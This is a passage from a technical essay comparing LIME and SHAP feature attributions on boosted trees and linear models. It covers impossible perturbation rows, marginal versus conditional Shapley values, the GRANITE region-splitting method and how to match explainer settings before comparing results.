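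Boosting may cancel some of the asymmetry, because some trees will test A first and others B. It won't cancel all of it if one feature is usually the better first split. One-split trees have no asymmetry, and the two versions match as long as the background rows have the same proportions as the training data.

Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated. This claim is slightly too strong, given the one-split case, and they don't measure the difference. A direct comparison would be easy, since both versions run on the same trained model.

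### Rows that couldn't exist

LIME and the usual forms of SHAP run the model on inputs describing people who couldn't exist. Salih and colleagues point out that SHAP fills in missing values without regard to the known ones, which makes sense only if the features are uncorrelated, and that LIME also treats features as independent. To explain a prediction for a 22-year-old, for example, either method may run the model on a 22-year-old with 35 years of work experience.

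KernelSHAP and LIME build different kinds of unrealistic rows. KernelSHAP usually copies all the absent values from one background row, so those values fit together, though they may clash with the known ones. LIME draws each feature separately, so any pair of values can clash.

Impossible rows make no difference to the attributions on a linear model. The model extends the same straight line into regions without data, and the other features' terms still cancel out there. A tree returns the value of the leaf the row lands in. That value comes from real rows that may look quite different, so the tree's predictions for impossible rows can be almost arbitrary.

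Suppose A and B always occur together, half of people have both, and C is independent and also present in half of people. Three models make identical predictions for every real person:

- **Linear:** 5A + 5B + 4.8C
- **Tree, "and":** 10 if the person has A and B, plus 4.8 for C
- **Tree, "or":** 10 if the person has A or B, plus 4.8 for C

For someone with all three features, the attributions are as follows. SHAP uses real people as background rows.

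| Model | SHAP: A, B, C | LIME: A, B, C | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.5, 2.5, 2.4 | 5.0, 5.0, 4.8 | Yes |
| Tree, "and" | 2.5, 2.5, 2.4 | 5.7, 5.7, 4.8 | Yes |
| Tree, "or" | 2.5, 2.5, 2.4 | 4.3, 4.3, 4.8 | No |

LIME and SHAP agree about the first two models and disagree about the third, although the models make the same prediction for every real person. The two trees differ only for people who have A or B but not both, and no such people exist.

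If features A and B matched perfectly in the training data, a tree that had split on one would gain nothing by splitting on the other. In practice, features more often match in something like 98% of rows. A tree can then create leaves for the cases where A and B differ, but it estimates the values of those leaves from few rows. LIME samples A and B independently, so they differ in about half of its samples, and these leaves get far more weight than they have in the training data.

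In linear models, correlation can instead make attributions vary from one trained model to another. If A and B always match, then 5A + 5B, 10A and 20A − 10B all give the same predictions on the training data, and the attributions depend on which one training produces. For any given set of weights, LIME and SHAP explain the same straight line, so correlation doesn't make them disagree.

Predictions for unrealistic rows can greatly affect an explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real data but looked harmless in LIME and KernelSHAP explanations, because the models behaved differently on the artificial rows that the explainers create. An ordinary boosted model isn't designed to do this, but nothing in its training prevents strange predictions where it has no data.

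### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

One way to avoid impossible rows is to draw the absent features from people who resemble the instance on the known features. This gives conditional Shapley values. The standard method draws the absent features without regard to the known values, which gives marginal, or "interventional", Shapley values.

*GRANITE* has an example in which the two diverge even for a feature with a straight-line effect:

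f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₃ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ is normally distributed around X₃ with a standard deviation of 1. X₁ and X₂ are independent of everything else. When only X₄ is known, the marginal version changes the expected output by 2x₄. The conditional version changes it by 2x₄ plus the expected value of X₃ given x₄, because a high X₄ is evidence that X₃ is 1.

We can work out the Shapley values for X₃ and X₄ from this. The expected value of X₃ given x₄ is tanh(x₄), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For an instance where both features equal 1:

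| Version | X₃ | X₄ | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 2 | X₄ |
| Conditional | 1.62 | 1.38 | X₃ |

In the conditional version, X₃ gets credit for X₄'s effect because knowing X₃ helps predict X₄. The totals are the same, but the ranking reverses. The interaction between X₁ and X₂ does not contribute to this reversal, so the same thing would happen with the linear model X₃ + 2X₄.

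*GRANITE* includes a general formula for the difference. When the features in S are known, the conditional expected output exceeds the marginal one by

δ(x, S) = E[(r − 1) · f(x_S, X_rest)]

X_rest stands for the absent features, drawn from the background data, and r is how many times as likely those values become once we know the features in S. Subtracting one set of Shapley values from the other gives the Shapley values of δ. If the features are independent, r is always 1 and the two sets are equal.

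For a linear model, δ is the sum, over the absent features, of each feature's weight times the change in its mean, so dependence that leaves the means unchanged has no effect. For a tree, δ depends on how the chance of landing in each leaf changes, and that can change even when the means don't. Suppose a model uses X₄ but not X₃, and X₃ affects only the spread of X₄, not its mean. On the linear model 2X₄, both versions give X₃ zero credit. On a tree that predicts 10 when X₄ is above some high threshold, the conditional version gives X₃ some credit, because a wider spread makes X₄ more likely to cross the threshold. Trees are therefore vulnerable to more forms of this mismatch than linear models are.

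Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Janzing and colleagues that marginal and conditional values can differ by an arbitrary factor when two features are perfectly correlated. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, supplemented by conditional values when the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. Conditional values require an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to get and can be wrong.

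LIME and KernelSHAP use marginal sampling by default, so users rarely get the fully conditional version by accident. Path-dependent TreeSHAP is an exception because it partly conditions on the known features. In the example with A, B and C, it used the link between A and B when A was known but not when B was known. A fully conditional calculation would have assigned 3 to both A and B, the same as the interventional calculation.

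### Looking for regions where the versions agree

Like FD-Trees, *GRANITE* can split the data into regions, but it does so to reduce the effect of dependence between features rather than interactions. In the example, splitting on X₃ is enough because X₃ is constant within each half. X₄ then carries no information about X₃, so the marginal and conditional versions agree.

On real data, the algorithm searches for splits much as FD-Trees does, but each split has to bring the marginal and conditional explanations closer together. It runs the model on every pairing of up to about 1,000 rows, taking one feature from one row and the rest from the other. Averaging over all the pairings gives the marginal explanation, and averaging only over rows that are similar on the known features gives the conditional one. After splitting to a set depth, the algorithm removes splits that narrow the gap too little.

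Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on the Washington bike-rental data with boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They compared partial dependence with M-plots, which average the predictions for rows with similar values of a feature. They also compared permutation importance with a conditional variant that shuffles a feature only among similar rows. The table shows the percentage of the original disagreement that remained after splitting, averaged over five random seeds.

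| Explanations | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and M-plots | Boosted trees | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| | Neural network | 37 | 15 | 11 |
| | Random forest | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| Permutation and conditional importance | Boosted trees | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| | Neural network | 21 | 9 | 2 |
| | Random forest | 22 | 10 | 5 |

Three levels of splits removed at least 84% of the disagreement in every case. In the boosted model, the marginal effects of temperature and humidity differed noticeably from their conditional effects at low and high values, and splitting on hour and temperature brought the two kinds of effect close together.

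The three types of model responded similarly, but dependence may still affect them unequally, because each percentage is relative to the model's own starting point. A model with twice as much disagreement could have the same figures. The comparison didn't include a linear model. As with FD-Trees, some of the reduction may come simply from the smaller regions.

The experiment didn't include LIME, and each set of splits targeted either interactions or dependence. Herbinger and colleagues say that removing both could take many splits. They also expect the method to work best when effects change abruptly, because smooth changes need more regions. The method should therefore suit tree models with a few large steps better than those with hundreds of small ones.

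### Matching the settings before comparing

Sarpong and Commey, in their taxonomy of July 2026, argue that disagreement between two explainers is informative about the model only to the extent that the explainers share four choices. These are the value function (what it means for a feature to be absent), the baseline, the perturbation distribution and, for methods that follow a path from the baseline to the instance, the path. Otherwise the disagreement reflects the choices. They propose a check in four steps:

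1. Make sure both methods explain the same output and define features in the same way.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no mismatch.

The first step in comparing LIME and SHAP on a boosted classifier is to put both on the same output scale, which is easy. We can either give TreeExplainer background rows and have it explain probabilities, or run LIME in regression mode on a function that returns log-odds. The second option is better for testing whether trees themselves cause disagreement, because it keeps the logistic curve from adding interactions to either the boosted or the linear model.

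The second step is harder, because LIME draws features independently and SHAP's background rows keep their correlations. One solution is to shuffle each column of the background data separately before giving it to SHAP. In the "or" tree above, this changes SHAP's attributions from 2.5, 2.5 and 2.4 to 1.25, 1.25 and 2.4, so SHAP now ranks C first, as LIME does. The shuffled data contain even more people who could not exist, so shuffling is useful for diagnosing a disagreement but not for explaining a loan decision to an applicant.

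Taken literally, Sarpong and Commey's principle would rule out nearly every comparison between LIME and SHAP. They note that KernelSHAP is a special case of LIME with particular weights and no regularisation, so if every choice matched, the two methods would be identical.

Disagreement that comes from a single known difference is also more informative than the principle implies. With shared background data, for example, any disagreement between partial dependence and SHAP proves that the model contains interactions. Likewise, if marginal and conditional Shapley values differ, the features must be dependent in a way that matters for the model. *GRANITE* uses such disagreement to decide where to split. We can't interpret a disagreement with several possible causes, such as the one between default LIME on probabilities and path-dependent TreeSHAP on log-odds.

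### Default settings are what users compare

A reasonable objection to matching the settings is that few users do so in practice. Someone who runs two explainers on a loan model usually accepts the defaults and compares the results as they come, so an analysis with perfectly matched settings would leave out part of the disagreement they see.

Explanations are easier to compare when a tool displays them together. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for a random forest, along with rules extracted from its trees. Users judge agreement by eye and treat contradictions as a reason to look more closely at the model. Three specialists who tried it found that it helped them spot influential features and avoid trusting predictions too much.

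A contradiction on such a screen could come from the model or from the settings, and a domain expert cannot tell which by looking. If XGBoost replaced the forest, TreeSHAP's output would be in log-odds by default, while LIME's would be in probabilities. An expert might then spend time looking for a medical or financial reason for a difference that could be removed by setting one argument in the code.

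The objection is right about what users experience, but it changes the claim about boosted trees. The claim that LIME and SHAP agree less on boosted trees could be true of default outputs but false, or much weaker, once the settings match. A study can test both versions by scoring agreement twice on each model, first with the defaults and then with the same output scale and background data. If the gap between boosted trees and the linear model shrinks in the second comparison, users could remove that much of it without changing the model.
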